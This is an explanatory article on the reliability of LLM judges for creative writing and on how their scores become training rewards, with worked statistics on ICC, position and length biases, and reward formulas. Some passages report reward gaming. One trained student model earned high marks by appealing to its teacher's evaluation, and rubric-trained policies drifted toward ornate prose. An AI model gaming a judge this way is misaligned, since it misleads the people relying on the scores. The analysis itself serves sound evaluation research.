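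Raters can disagree without making an error. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate careless mistakes from real differences in how raters read the task, and add a third source of variation, which occurs when a rater finds two answers reasonable but can give only one. The marks of 9 and 7 for Ines's character depth in the lighthouse passage are both defensible and differ because of interpretation, but an ICC counts the difference as noise. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, which would show whether a judge that gave a 7 would also have accepted a 9.

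### Changing the prompt

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce different verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two wordings on ten questions, with twenty pairwise comparisons per question for each wording. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both wordings on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions are too few for a reliable percentage, but with twenty comparisons per wording, chance in single runs is unlikely to explain every change.

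For stories, the best evidence on what to include in the prompt comes from Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel. Adding HANNA's descriptions of the marks lowered Beluga-13B's average score from 3.38 to 3.06 out of 5 but left Mistral-7B's almost unchanged. In another version, adding a human-written story for reference, which the judge was told not to rate, lowered Llama-13B's average from 3.52 to 2.82. It also made Beluga-13B's scores more consistent across runs on five of the six dimensions.

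The order of the dimensions also affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score 96 human-written HANNA stories on all six dimensions in one call, and rotated their order. The gap between a dimension's average score in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.25 to 0.45 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge. Some gap would appear by chance, but the effect of position was statistically significant in 34 of 36 cases. Qwen3.5-9B showed the largest effect, scoring engagement 0.52 points above its usual average when that dimension came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

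Xu and colleagues also had the judges score one dimension at a time and varied the order in which the prompt described the five marks. Each mark appeared equally often in each position, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. On the HANNA stories, Gemma-3-27B chose the mark described last 29% of the time and the one described first 14% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose the first, while order had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-120B. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the effect by about a third.

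Xu and colleagues found that changing the order often shifts some candidates' scores more than others, so keeping to one order doesn't cancel out the effect. On chatbot answers and news summaries, with four candidates per prompt, they compared the usual order with an average over ten orders, and the top candidate changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because repeating one order gives nearly the same whole number every time, while averaging ten orders gives fractions. They could not run this test on HANNA because they had only one story per prompt.

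The labels for the marks also affect the scores judges give. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed one feature of the prompt at a time and counted how many marks changed. The table shows the results for two of their five judges on 2,780 answers to varied requests, none of them chosen to test fiction.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: marks changed | Qwen3-8B: marks changed |
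|---|---|---|
| Describe the marks from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| Describe the marks in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Use letters, E to A, for the marks | 18% | 31% |
| Use Roman numerals | 17% | 33% |
| Add an example answer worth a 5 | 46% | 36% |

Most of the marks that changed moved by a single point, and some would probably have changed even with the same prompt. Adding the example answer worth a 5 changed GPT-4o's marks more than anything else did, but it also improved their agreement with people, so a changed mark isn't necessarily a worse one. Examples worth 1 to 4 were riskier, because several judges then gave other answers marks close to the example's. A story prompt has many good answers, so an example story might also lead the judge to favour stories that resemble it.

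A judge should change its verdict when the meaning of its criteria changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the criteria for judging answers to medical questions, so that an answer that had passed should now fail. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong, but the test is still useful because a judge that ignores its rubric would look stable in every other test described here.

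### Swapping the order of two stories

Unlike direct scoring, pairwise comparison requires putting one story before the other. Rajendhran and colleagues showed two judges the same pairs of stories in both orders and counted how often each judge gave the same verdict both times. They grouped the pairs by how far apart the judge's own rubric scores for the two stories were.

| Difference in rubric score | Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its verdict | Gemini 3 Flash kept its verdict |
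|---|---|---|
| 0–5 points | 31% | 58% |
| 5–15 | 31% | 52% |
| 15–30 | 31% | 64% |
| 30–60 | 50% | 85% |
| Over 60 | 87% | 99% |

A judge choosing at random would keep its verdict half the time when the order of the two stories was swapped. If ties weren't allowed, 31% means that Gemini 3.1 Pro usually chose by position when the scores were less than 30 points apart. It also scored Claude Opus 4.6's stories 83.0 on the rubric and GPT-5.4-mini's 74.9, but picked Claude's in only 9% of pairwise comparisons between them. The same model can therefore be a usable judge with one method and a poor one with another. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash for all their main pairwise rankings and ran each comparison in both orders.

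### When a high ICC misleads

Suppose half the stories in a test are competent and deserve an 8, and half are gibberish and deserve a 2. The judges can all tell the two kinds apart, but their marks within each kind vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. The variance between stories is 3² = 9 and the noise variance is 1, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Despite this high ICC, the marks can't be used to tell which of two competent stories is better.

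Pooling different tasks can have a similar effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues found an ICC of 0.944 for the average of six model judges across all 150 of their items on the 0–5 scale, but only 0.632 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench and 0.573 for the summaries in SummEval. They call this a "reliability illusion" because the overall figure came mostly from tasks with clearer answers, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Converting these figures to a single judge gives a larger drop, from about 0.74 overall to about 0.22 for MT-Bench and 0.18 for SummEval.

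The human raters were more reliable, at 0.899 and 0.930 on the same two tasks. Part of the gap arises because their average covers twelve people, while the models' average covers only six. With six people, the figures would be about 0.82 and 0.87, still well above the models'. So people could agree on differences between the items, at least in these small non-fiction sets.

The same problem affects the ICC of 0.973 for repeated runs of Story Quality. The spread of 8.3 points between runs corresponds to a variance of about 69. An ICC of 0.973 means that this is only 2.7% of the total variance, so the stories' own scores must have had a standard deviation of about 50 points. That is plausible for a test that included both very weak and very strong models.

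Stories written by one model for the same prompt will usually be much closer together. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 points. This number is an assumption made for the calculation, not a measurement. If the noise stays the same, the ICC is

10² / (10² + 8.3²) = 100 / 169 = 0.59

The judge is as consistent as before, but chance now accounts for 41% of the variation in scores. This result is only a rough guide to the current rubric, whose scale is slightly shorter. Reducing the noise in proportion would give an ICC of 0.62. The noise estimate of 8.3 is also an average over good and bad stories, and the noise may differ between them. An easy direct test would be to have the training judge score several stories for each of many prompts, repeat the scoring a few times, and calculate the ICC within each prompt.

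### What averaging recovers

Averaging several runs divides the random noise by the square root of the number of runs. The table continues the example, with a standard deviation of 10 points between stories. The last column is the chance of ranking two stories correctly when their true scores are 10 points apart, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Runs averaged | Remaining noise | ICC | Chance of the right order |
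|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 points | 0.59 | 80% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.81 | 93% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.88 | 97% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.94 | Over 99% |

The first few repeated runs help most, and their cost is perhaps small by the standards of model training. Rajendhran and colleagues spent about $60 on their judge for each model they trained, so five times as many scores would have raised that to about $300, on top of about $400 for computing.

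Averaging repeated runs makes a judge's scores more reliable, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias and can make the judge choose the worse story more often. Suppose a plain story deserves 50 points and an ornate one 47, but the judge always gives ornate prose 6 points too many. Over many runs, the average scores will approach 50 and 53. The ornate story gets the higher score about 60% of the time with one run each, 79% with ten runs, and more than 99% with a hundred.

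Varying whatever causes the error works better than repeating the same prompt. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, averaging scores over ten different orders of the mark descriptions improved agreement with human ratings. Repeating a single order ten times gave 8% of that improvement, while averaging three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. The judges with the strongest position preferences generally gained the most.

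Using several judges can cancel out their individual preferences, but not a preference they all share. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether rewriting rubrics to make them clearer, without using any human ratings, would improve the scores. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

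## Validity: whether the scores match readers' judgements

Readers disagree about stories, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In the human evaluation by Rajendhran and colleagues, two annotators practised on eight texts and then rated 60 texts written by three models. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for their overall marks was 0.538 for the average of the two annotators and about 0.37 for one annotator alone.

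Annotators can give a story matching marks and still disagree about it. Both annotators gave an overall 4 to the story about a hacker on a first date, but one objected to its logic and the other to how little of the date and the setting it included. For a story about a shy synthesizer enthusiast in Osaka, their marks for the separate dimensions both averaged 3.71, yet the annotator who found many of its jokes too "try hard" gave it 4 overall, while the one who said it felt like talking with a friend gave it 3.

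### How closely a perfect judge could match readers

Even a judge whose scores perfectly reflected the tastes readers share, with no random error, couldn't predict the private taste and carelessness in each reader's marks. The highest correlation to expect between its scores and the human marks is therefore the square root of the marks' reliability. The table starts from the annotators' intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures that reliability.

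| Readers averaged per story | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

A correlation of 0.6 with one reader's marks may be about as high as a judge can reach, but the limit is well above 0.6 for the average of ten readers. The annotators' marks should correlate with each other at only about 0.37, and a judge could agree with each annotator better than that. These figures are rough because they come from only 60 texts and rest on the ICC, which, unlike a correlation, falls when one annotator is stricter than the other.

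In pairwise comparisons, a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on how many readers contributed to each verdict. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the first of two stories. Two random readers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that picks the majority's favourite will agree with one random reader 70% of the time, and with the majority of eleven random readers 92% of the time. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be excellent if each verdict came from one reader, but mediocre if it came from eleven.

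Disagreement among readers can't explain why one judge does worse than another on the same stories, or why a judge's errors all favour the same kind of prose. Averaging readers' scores can also hide opposite tastes. If half the readers give an experimental story a 9 and half give it a 3, a judge that predicts the average of 6 is three points off for every reader.

### Experts and casual readers

Researchers also have to decide which readers a judge should match. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1982 study by Amabile in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. But the three English teachers in Chiang and Lee's experiment hardly agreed about which stories were likable.

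In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), casual readers found short, anonymous fragments of novels hard to rate. They still ranked the most literary fragment above the least literary one, in line with earlier survey ratings. Some other fragments ranked differently than in the survey, perhaps because readers no longer had expectations based on the genre or the author's gender.

A quiz in the *New York Times* asked readers to choose between passages by famous authors and by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports that quiz takers split evenly between Claude's passage and one from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. Claude had seen each author's passage and written its own version, so the quiz tested prose style, not the ability to invent a story. The quiz can't show whether the same readers would still split evenly after 300 pages,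 or whether literary critics would agree with them.

### What Reddit upvotes measure

Fein and colleagues used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. Their test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, which average 550 words. A separate training set has 43,827 pairs.

Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality because earlier stories have longer to collect votes. The researchers therefore used only pairs in which the later story got more votes. They also left out stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. They balanced the remaining pairs so that the winner was the longer story about half the time.

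| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained to score each story separately | 78% |
| Trained to pick one of two stories | 78% |
| Trained to explain its choice and then pick | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training | 73% |
| Other leading models, without special training | About 70% |
| Small open models, without special training | 56–60% |

The first judge in the table is a reward model, a language model adapted to output a number for each text. It learns from pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first story wins:

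1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning a comparison, and a one-point lead raises a story's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the actual winners more probable. The model therefore produces a separate score for each story even though it was trained only on comparisons.

An upvote shows that someone who opened a story liked it enough to click, but not why, and readers who gave up halfway leave no record. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, surprising humour or clever wordplay. Many losers felt dry or confusing, but most were not notably ungrammatical or incoherent. A rubric that mainly checks for defects would therefore miss much of what these readers voted for. The trained models may outperform Claude partly because they learned this forum's tastes, which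 might not help with other readers.

Some of the votes are also close enough that chance could have decided them. The smallest winning count was 14 votes, and the losing story could have had 10. If 24 votes were split at random between two equally appealing stories, the margin would be at least that large 54% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore fall short of 100% agreement with the votes, although it's impossible to say by how much without knowing how many pairs were this close.

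The researchers also tested the reward model on machine-written stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. A group of 46 crowd workers generally agreed with its choices. This is a fairly easy test, because the best and worst of 64 stories should differ more than two stories picked at random.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. The conference version of Fein and colleagues' paper, published in March 2026, still gives 73% as the best result without special training. Another method gives the judge a reference story to compare with each candidate. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method with the Torrance-based test of creative writing and reports 75% agreement with human assessments on pairs of stories. The method may fail if every candidate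 is far worse than the reference, since they could all get the lowest mark.

### Newer judges and longer texts

Chen and colleagues tested newer judges on longer texts in LongJudgeBench, which has 1,944 items across five kinds of writing. Its creative-writing part has 526 comparisons in English and Chinese, and the texts average about 3,500 tokens. The human preferences depend on qualities such as style, creativity and emotional effect. Each judge read every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results.

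The last column of the table below, calculated from the published figures, shows each judge's accuracy on the pairs where it kept its verdict after the order changed. A judge that reverses its verdict is right once and wrong once, so each of those pairs counts as half correct in its overall accuracy. The calculation removes these pairs and assumes that the judge never declared a tie or failed to answer.

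| Judge | Agreed with people | Agreed when given a rubric | Kept its verdict in both orders | Agreed with people on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 78.7% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% | 84.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 82.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 57.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 38.0% | 72% |
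| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 89.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 54.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 21.3% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 had the most consistent verdicts, but they were only slightly better than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed most of its verdicts, but agreed with people on 72% of the pairs where it didn't. Those pairs were probably easier, so discarding the reversed verdicts would improve accuracy but leave many pairs undecided. With 526 comparisons, each figure in the first column has a margin of error of about four points, so the ranking of the middle judges is uncertain.

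Giving judges a rubric barely changed how often they preferred the stories that people preferred, with the average rising from 57.7% to 57.8%. On one of the two sets of research reports, a rubric raised the average from 54.8% to 70.8%. Those reports had clearer criteria, which the judges may have been able to check one by one.

The two benchmarks use different texts, languages and human judgements, and Chen and colleagues tested no Claude models, so these results don't show that newer judges are worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There is less evidence on whole books. Yang and Jin's best correlation between GPT-4o's scores and Goodreads ratings was 0.152, at which the scores and ratings would rank only about 55% of pairs of books in the same order. Earlier tests with continuity errors or deliberately damaged stories show whether a judge notices a fault, but not whether readers mind it.

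### Length

Before Fein and colleagues balanced their story pairs for length, the winning story was the longer one 65% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer story would have scored 65% on those pairs, higher than the small open models scored on the balanced test. On the balanced pairs, the same judge would score 50%.

Readers may have had good reasons to prefer the longer stories, which had more room to develop characters or set up a twist. But a judge that learns to treat length as a sign of quality will also reward padding. When the researchers trained a small reward model without balancing for length, it usually chose the longer story, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%.

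A long text can also seem more thorough than it is. Chen and colleagues describe a 12,000-token answer to a chemistry question that covered many general topics but spent only a few sentences on what the user had asked. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A story could similarly pad its scenes without developing its plot. Story Quality's penalties, by contrast, favoured very short stories.

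### Machine-written and human-written prose

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people, including academics, students and people outside universities, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each dimension in a separate call and repeated the process three times. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written each story. The table shows six of the dimensions.

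| Dimension | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the machine stories slightly higher on ten of the eleven dimensions, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven. It favoured them more strongly than people did on nine dimensions, with the largest difference on novelty. It favoured them less strongly than people did on elaboration and overall creativity, probably because the human stories were already close to the maximum mark.

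Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. But Llama 3.3 70B wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for machine-written prose in general. The comparison is limited because the human and machine stories answered different prompts and most of the participants were native Italian speakers. Participants who chose to read in Italian saw the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the stories sound more like machine prose and hidden a difference that people would otherwise have noticed.

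The judge's marks also correlated weakly with people's ratings of individual stories. For the human stories, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Only about two people rated each story, so even a good judge's marks would often have failed to match their preferences. But that alone is unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation for surprise, unless readers barely agree about surprise. People's marks for creativity correlated mainly with novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

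The judge gave all 100 machine stories a 5 for originality, value, overall creativity and three other dimensions, so its scores on these dimensions couldn't distinguish between the five models that wrote the stories, let alone between stories by the same model. The rubric may be partly responsible, because it reserves a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". Most competent stories contain clear evidence of some originality, so a judge could follow this wording and still give nearly all of them a 5. The template for the judge's instructions also has no place for the writing prompt, although two dimensions measure how well the story fulfils it.

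This experiment used only one judge, and others may not share its preference. With the Story Quality rubric, GPT-5.4 gave the human stories an average of 68.7, higher than the stories from every model tested except GPT-5.4 itself. That rubric penalises habits common in machine writing, which may have helped the human stories.

Labels can push judgements the other way. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that both people and language models favour text labelled as human-written. A judge might therefore prefer machine prose when the source is hidden but score the same prose lower when it is labelled as machine-written. Hiding the source, as Tutone and colleagues did, avoids this effect.

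### High marks for literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models would give high scores to writing that sounded literary but meant almost nothing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes his experiment. He started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and noticing a surveillance camera, then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from categories such as the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated the versions out of 10 for literary quality, and he repeated the tests many times.

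The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering. One of the most extreme versions began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and went on to describe photons whispering prayers. It has rare words and a mood, but it's hard to say what happens in it. In another test, Heilig added nonsense to an argument the model had to evaluate, which could raise or lower the model's assessment.

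Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. GPT later described some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", which made him suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If so, the model's marks for those exact phrases are now weak evidence of its taste, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to write new ones.

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, doubted that people are very different from language models. Researchers could test this by having readers rate the same sentences without knowing where they came from. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* offers a little evidence against him, because its readers didn't necessarily see foregrounded language, which draws attention to itself, as literary. But its fragments came from real novels, so readers might react differently to nonsense.

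Heilig has argued that OpenAI's training taught GPT-5 to write what other language models rate highly rather than what people find coherent. He found similar effects in several versions of GPT, which would fit with companies using models to judge one another's output during development. But his ratings show only what the models rate highly, not how they acquired that preference. It could also have come from human critics who praise difficult prose.

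*What is Good?* (2026) suggests another reason for the high marks. It analysed 30 of a model's chains of reasoning about the quality of different texts. The model gave clear, accurate news writing 6 out of 10 and literary writing that took risks 9 or 10. Its scores seemed to depend more on signs of deliberate choice than on freedom from error. Nonsense made of rare words can look full of deliberate choices, especially if the judge doesn't check whether the words make sense together.

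Researchers could test Heilig's explanation by training two copies of a model, one with rewards from a model judge and one without, and having both rate new sentences like his. The closest evidence so far is from Rajendhran and colleagues, who added the penalty for overwrought language after models trained towards the rubric's positive dimensions began to write purple prose. This suggests that a judge's rewards can make a model's writing more ornate, but the researchers did not test whether the trained models also came to prefer ornate writing when judging.

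Some judges favour strange prose, but Tutone and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B tended to give lower marks to stories with higher perplexity, meaning that their words were harder for a language model to predict. This tendency was strongest in the marks for originality and novelty. A judge may therefore overrate either smooth, predictable writing or wild imagery, so researchers need to test for both biases in the judge they plan to use.

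### Ranking models correctly while misjudging stories

A judge that often misjudges single stories can still rank models correctly, because random errors tend to cancel out over many stories. Suppose model A's stories are worth 70 points on average and model B's are worth 65, and each model's stories vary around its average with a standard deviation of 10. The judge adds a random error with a standard deviation of 15 to every score. It would put two stories that are 5 points apart in the right order only 59% of the time. The second column of the table shows how often it would rank the two models correctly, assuming normal distributions.

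| Stories scored per model | A ranks first: random error only | A ranks first: judge also overrates B by 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 45% |
| 10 | 73% | 35% |
| 100 | 98% | 12% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

Published rankings give this defence some support. Feng and colleagues' method correlated at 0.93 with human readers across ten models. In Rajendhran and colleagues' evaluation, the two annotators preferred the trained model's texts to the base model's in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The judge also put the trained model well ahead. But the annotators saw almost no difference between the trained model and the larger Qwen3.5-27B (51.2%), while the judge's Elo ratings on a different set of prompts imply a win rate of about 68%. Random errors in readers' choices pull win rates towards 50%, so some of this gap is expected.

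Averaging over repeated runs or over more stories doesn't remove a consistent bias. In the last column of the table, the judge overrates model B's style by 8 points, so B appears to be 3 points better than A, and scoring more stories makes the wrong ranking more certain. Llama 3.3 70B's preference for machine prose may be a real example. Its average scores over 100 stories from each group showed statistically clear differences on dimensions where people saw little or no difference.

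When the judge compares only model B's stories, the same bias does no harm if they are all equally ornate, because each gets the same 8 extra points and their order doesn't change. But if some are more ornate than others, the judge will favour those. A test that only ranks models can't reveal this, so researchers also need readers to compare several stories that one model wrote for the same prompt.

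## Turning scores into a training reward

Training with GRPO relies on comparisons of this kind, between stories that one model wrote for the same prompt. Each step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of stories for one prompt.
2. The judge scores each story.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each story's score.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. This gives each story's advantage.
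5. It adjusts the policy so that stories with positive advantages become more probable and stories with negative advantages less probable.

### A group of five integer scores

Suppose the judge gives five stories 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 7.2, so four stories are 0.2 below it and one is 0.8 above. The standard deviation is √((4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5) = 0.4. Dividing these differences by 0.4 gives an advantage of −0.5 for each 7 and +2 for the 8.

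Every word of a story gets the same advantage, so if the story that scored 8 has a superb opening and a rushed ending, the update makes both more likely. The policy can learn to favour the opening over the ending only by training on many other groups. A limit called clipping keeps a single update from changing the policy too much. With Rajendhran and colleagues' settings, the update stops raising the probability of a word in a high-scoring story once it has grown by 20% (say, from 10% to 12%). Many versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, but Rajendhran and colleagues switched this penalty off.

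If all five stories in a group get a 7, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. A judge that gives 80% of stories an 8 and the rest a 7 would give all five the same score about a third of the time, assuming the scores are independent.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 give the same advantages as 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8. A one-point lead that may be an accident therefore moves the policy as much as an eight-point lead that almost certainly isn't. The table shows how a few one-point scoring mistakes affect a group in which the last story really is the best.

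| The judge's mistake | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +2 |
| Overrates the first story | 8, 7, 7, 7, 8 | +1.2, −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, +1.2 |
| Underrates the last story | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Does both | 8, 7, 7, 7, 7 | +2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

Even occasional mistakes of this kind matter. If all five stories in a group deserve a 7 but the judge gives an 8 one time in ten, about 41% of such groups will contain at least one 8. Each of those groups produces a full-sized update towards stories that are no better than the others.

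The judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over hundreds of groups and mostly just waste training. But a consistent bias, such as giving an extra point for an ornate last line, keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

Training therefore needs a judge that can reliably distinguish between stories of similar quality. A high intraclass correlation on a mixture of good and terrible stories doesn't guarantee this. During training, the policy's stories may also become more alike in quality while the judge's errors stay the same size, so those errors account for more of each update.

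### A teacher that marks from 0 to 3

In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest rewards of this kind to test whether a language model could learn from less text if it also got feedback, as children do. They first trained the student model, GPT-2-small, to predict the next word in a collection of about 90 million words, repeated up to ten times. The model then repeatedly continued the opening "Once upon a time, in a faraway land", using at most 90 tokens each time.

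The teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, gave each continuation a whole number from 0 to 3 for readability, narrative coherence and creativity. Its prompt described every mark. For coherence, a 1 meant a confusing narrative with no logical flow, and a 2 meant a mostly coherent story that wasn't cut off. The prompt also told the teacher to "Be nice!" and to give three zeros to anything shorter than a sentence. The researchers added up the three marks and included a bonus for length:

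reward = (total marks / 9 + 0.4 × words / 100) / 1.4

An 82-word story with marks of 1, 2 and 3 gets (6/9 + 0.328) / 1.4 = 0.71. A further term penalised the student for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a prediction of it, rather than with the rewards of other stories in a group as GRPO does.

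In this formula, 28 extra words raise the reward as much as one extra mark. An 80-word continuation that earns no marks gets 0.23, while a 10-word continuation that earns two marks gets 0.19. The length bonus discourages the student from stopping early, but it also makes it easy to raise the reward without writing better.

Mayer Martins and colleagues trained six copies of the student, pretrained on between 20 million and 900 million words. Each wrote 331,200 stories. The 20-million-word copy learned to write longer stories, but the teacher still gave them almost no marks. The 90-million-word copy reached an average of 2.3 marks out of 9, more than the 500-million-word copy had scored before its own feedback training. The 900-million-word copy finished with the highest marks and the shortest stories, so it seems to have relied least on the length bonus.

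The researchers conclude that feedback using 1 million words of input improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of ordinary training. The 1 million figure excludes the roughly 20 million words the student model wrote. The feedback stage took 20 hours on one processor, compared with less than 10 hours for ordinary training on 900 million words.

Marks for creativity and coherence rose much more than marks for readability, where even the best copy rarely reached a 2. No human readers rated the stories, and the highest-scoring ones raise doubts about the teacher's marking. One, which included the clause "the moon was not frightened of telling her story", got full marks for creativity although it made little sense as a whole. The best-rewarded story from the 900-million-word copy got 8 marks out of 9 for talking about "a great story" without telling one. The researchers note that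 it appeals directly to the teacher's evaluation. But it appeared in the first 3% of training, so the student may have produced it by chance.

One sign of improvement doesn't depend on the teacher. On a separate test of keeping track of objects as they are moved, the 900-million-word copy's score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Its scores on grammar tests hardly changed.

### The POLARIS reward formula

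Full-length stories need a more complicated reward because the policy can fail in more ways. For POLARIS, Rajendhran and colleagues used 1,388 stories of 1,000 to 4,000 words from 100 anthologies, and had Gemini 3 Flash write a prompt to fit each one. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 160 steps with eight prompts per step, which took about 48 hours on four processors. Compute and judging cost just under $500 per model, not counting the anthologies or the evaluation afterwards. The model wrote five new stories per prompt, and judging cost about one cent per story.

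Gemini 3 Flash also scored the stories with the Story Quality rubric. The reward combines the rubric total with three penalties that a program can calculate without a judge:

quality = rubric total / 108

penalties = 1.5 × repetition + 0.8 × length + 1.0 × blank

reward = (quality × gate − penalties) × length scale

The program then limits the result to between −2 and 2.

| Part | How it works | What it is for |
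|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | Rises with repeated four-word sequences and duplicate lines | Discourages loops and padding |
| Length penalty | Starts when the story falls outside a range around the requested length | Keeps the policy close to the request |
| Blank penalty | Is 1 for a text under 150 words or with almost no visible characters, otherwise 0 | Discourages empty replies |
| Gate | Falls from 1 towards 0 as repetition rises, and is 0 for blank texts or extreme lengths | Stops a broken story from earning credit for quality |
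| Length scale | Is the square root of actual length divided by target length, but at least 0.15 | Offsets the inflated scores of very short stories |

Quality is the rubric total divided by 108, the highest possible total, so it can't exceed 1. Dividing by 108 sets the weight of quality relative to the penalties, though it wouldn't change the advantages if quality were the only term in the reward, because GRPO removes the scale. A repetition penalty of 0.1, for example, lowers the reward by 0.15 after weighting, which is equivalent to losing about 16 rubric points, and the gate also reduces the quality term.

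Suppose the prompt asks for 3,000 words. The length penalty doesn't apply between 2,550 and 3,750 words. A 3,000-word story with a rubric total of 54 and no repetition gets 54/108 = 0.50. Another story has the same rubric total, but it has only 1,920 words and a repetition penalty of 0.08. Its gate is 0.9, its length penalty is about 0.25 and its length scale is 0.8, so its reward is

(0.50 × 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.10

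Rajendhran and colleagues found that a dominant length penalty often made training unstable. They therefore kept it moderate and added the gentler length scale.

Limiting rewards to between −2 and 2 only partly prevents one disastrous story from shrinking the differences between the others' advantages. Suppose four stories earn 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and a fifth earns −4. The fifth story increases the standard deviation so much that the advantages of the best and worst of the other four differ by only 0.08. With the fifth reward limited to −2, they differ by 0.15. Without the fifth story, they would differ by 2.7.

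The length scale also favours longer stories when a group is tied on quality. If five stories with equal rubric totals and no penalties have 2,600, 2,700, 2,800, 2,900 and 3,000 words, their rewards differ by at most 7%, but GRPO scales these differences up to advantages from about −1.4 to +1.4. The group therefore trains the policy to write longer stories as strongly as a group that differs in quality might train it to write better ones.

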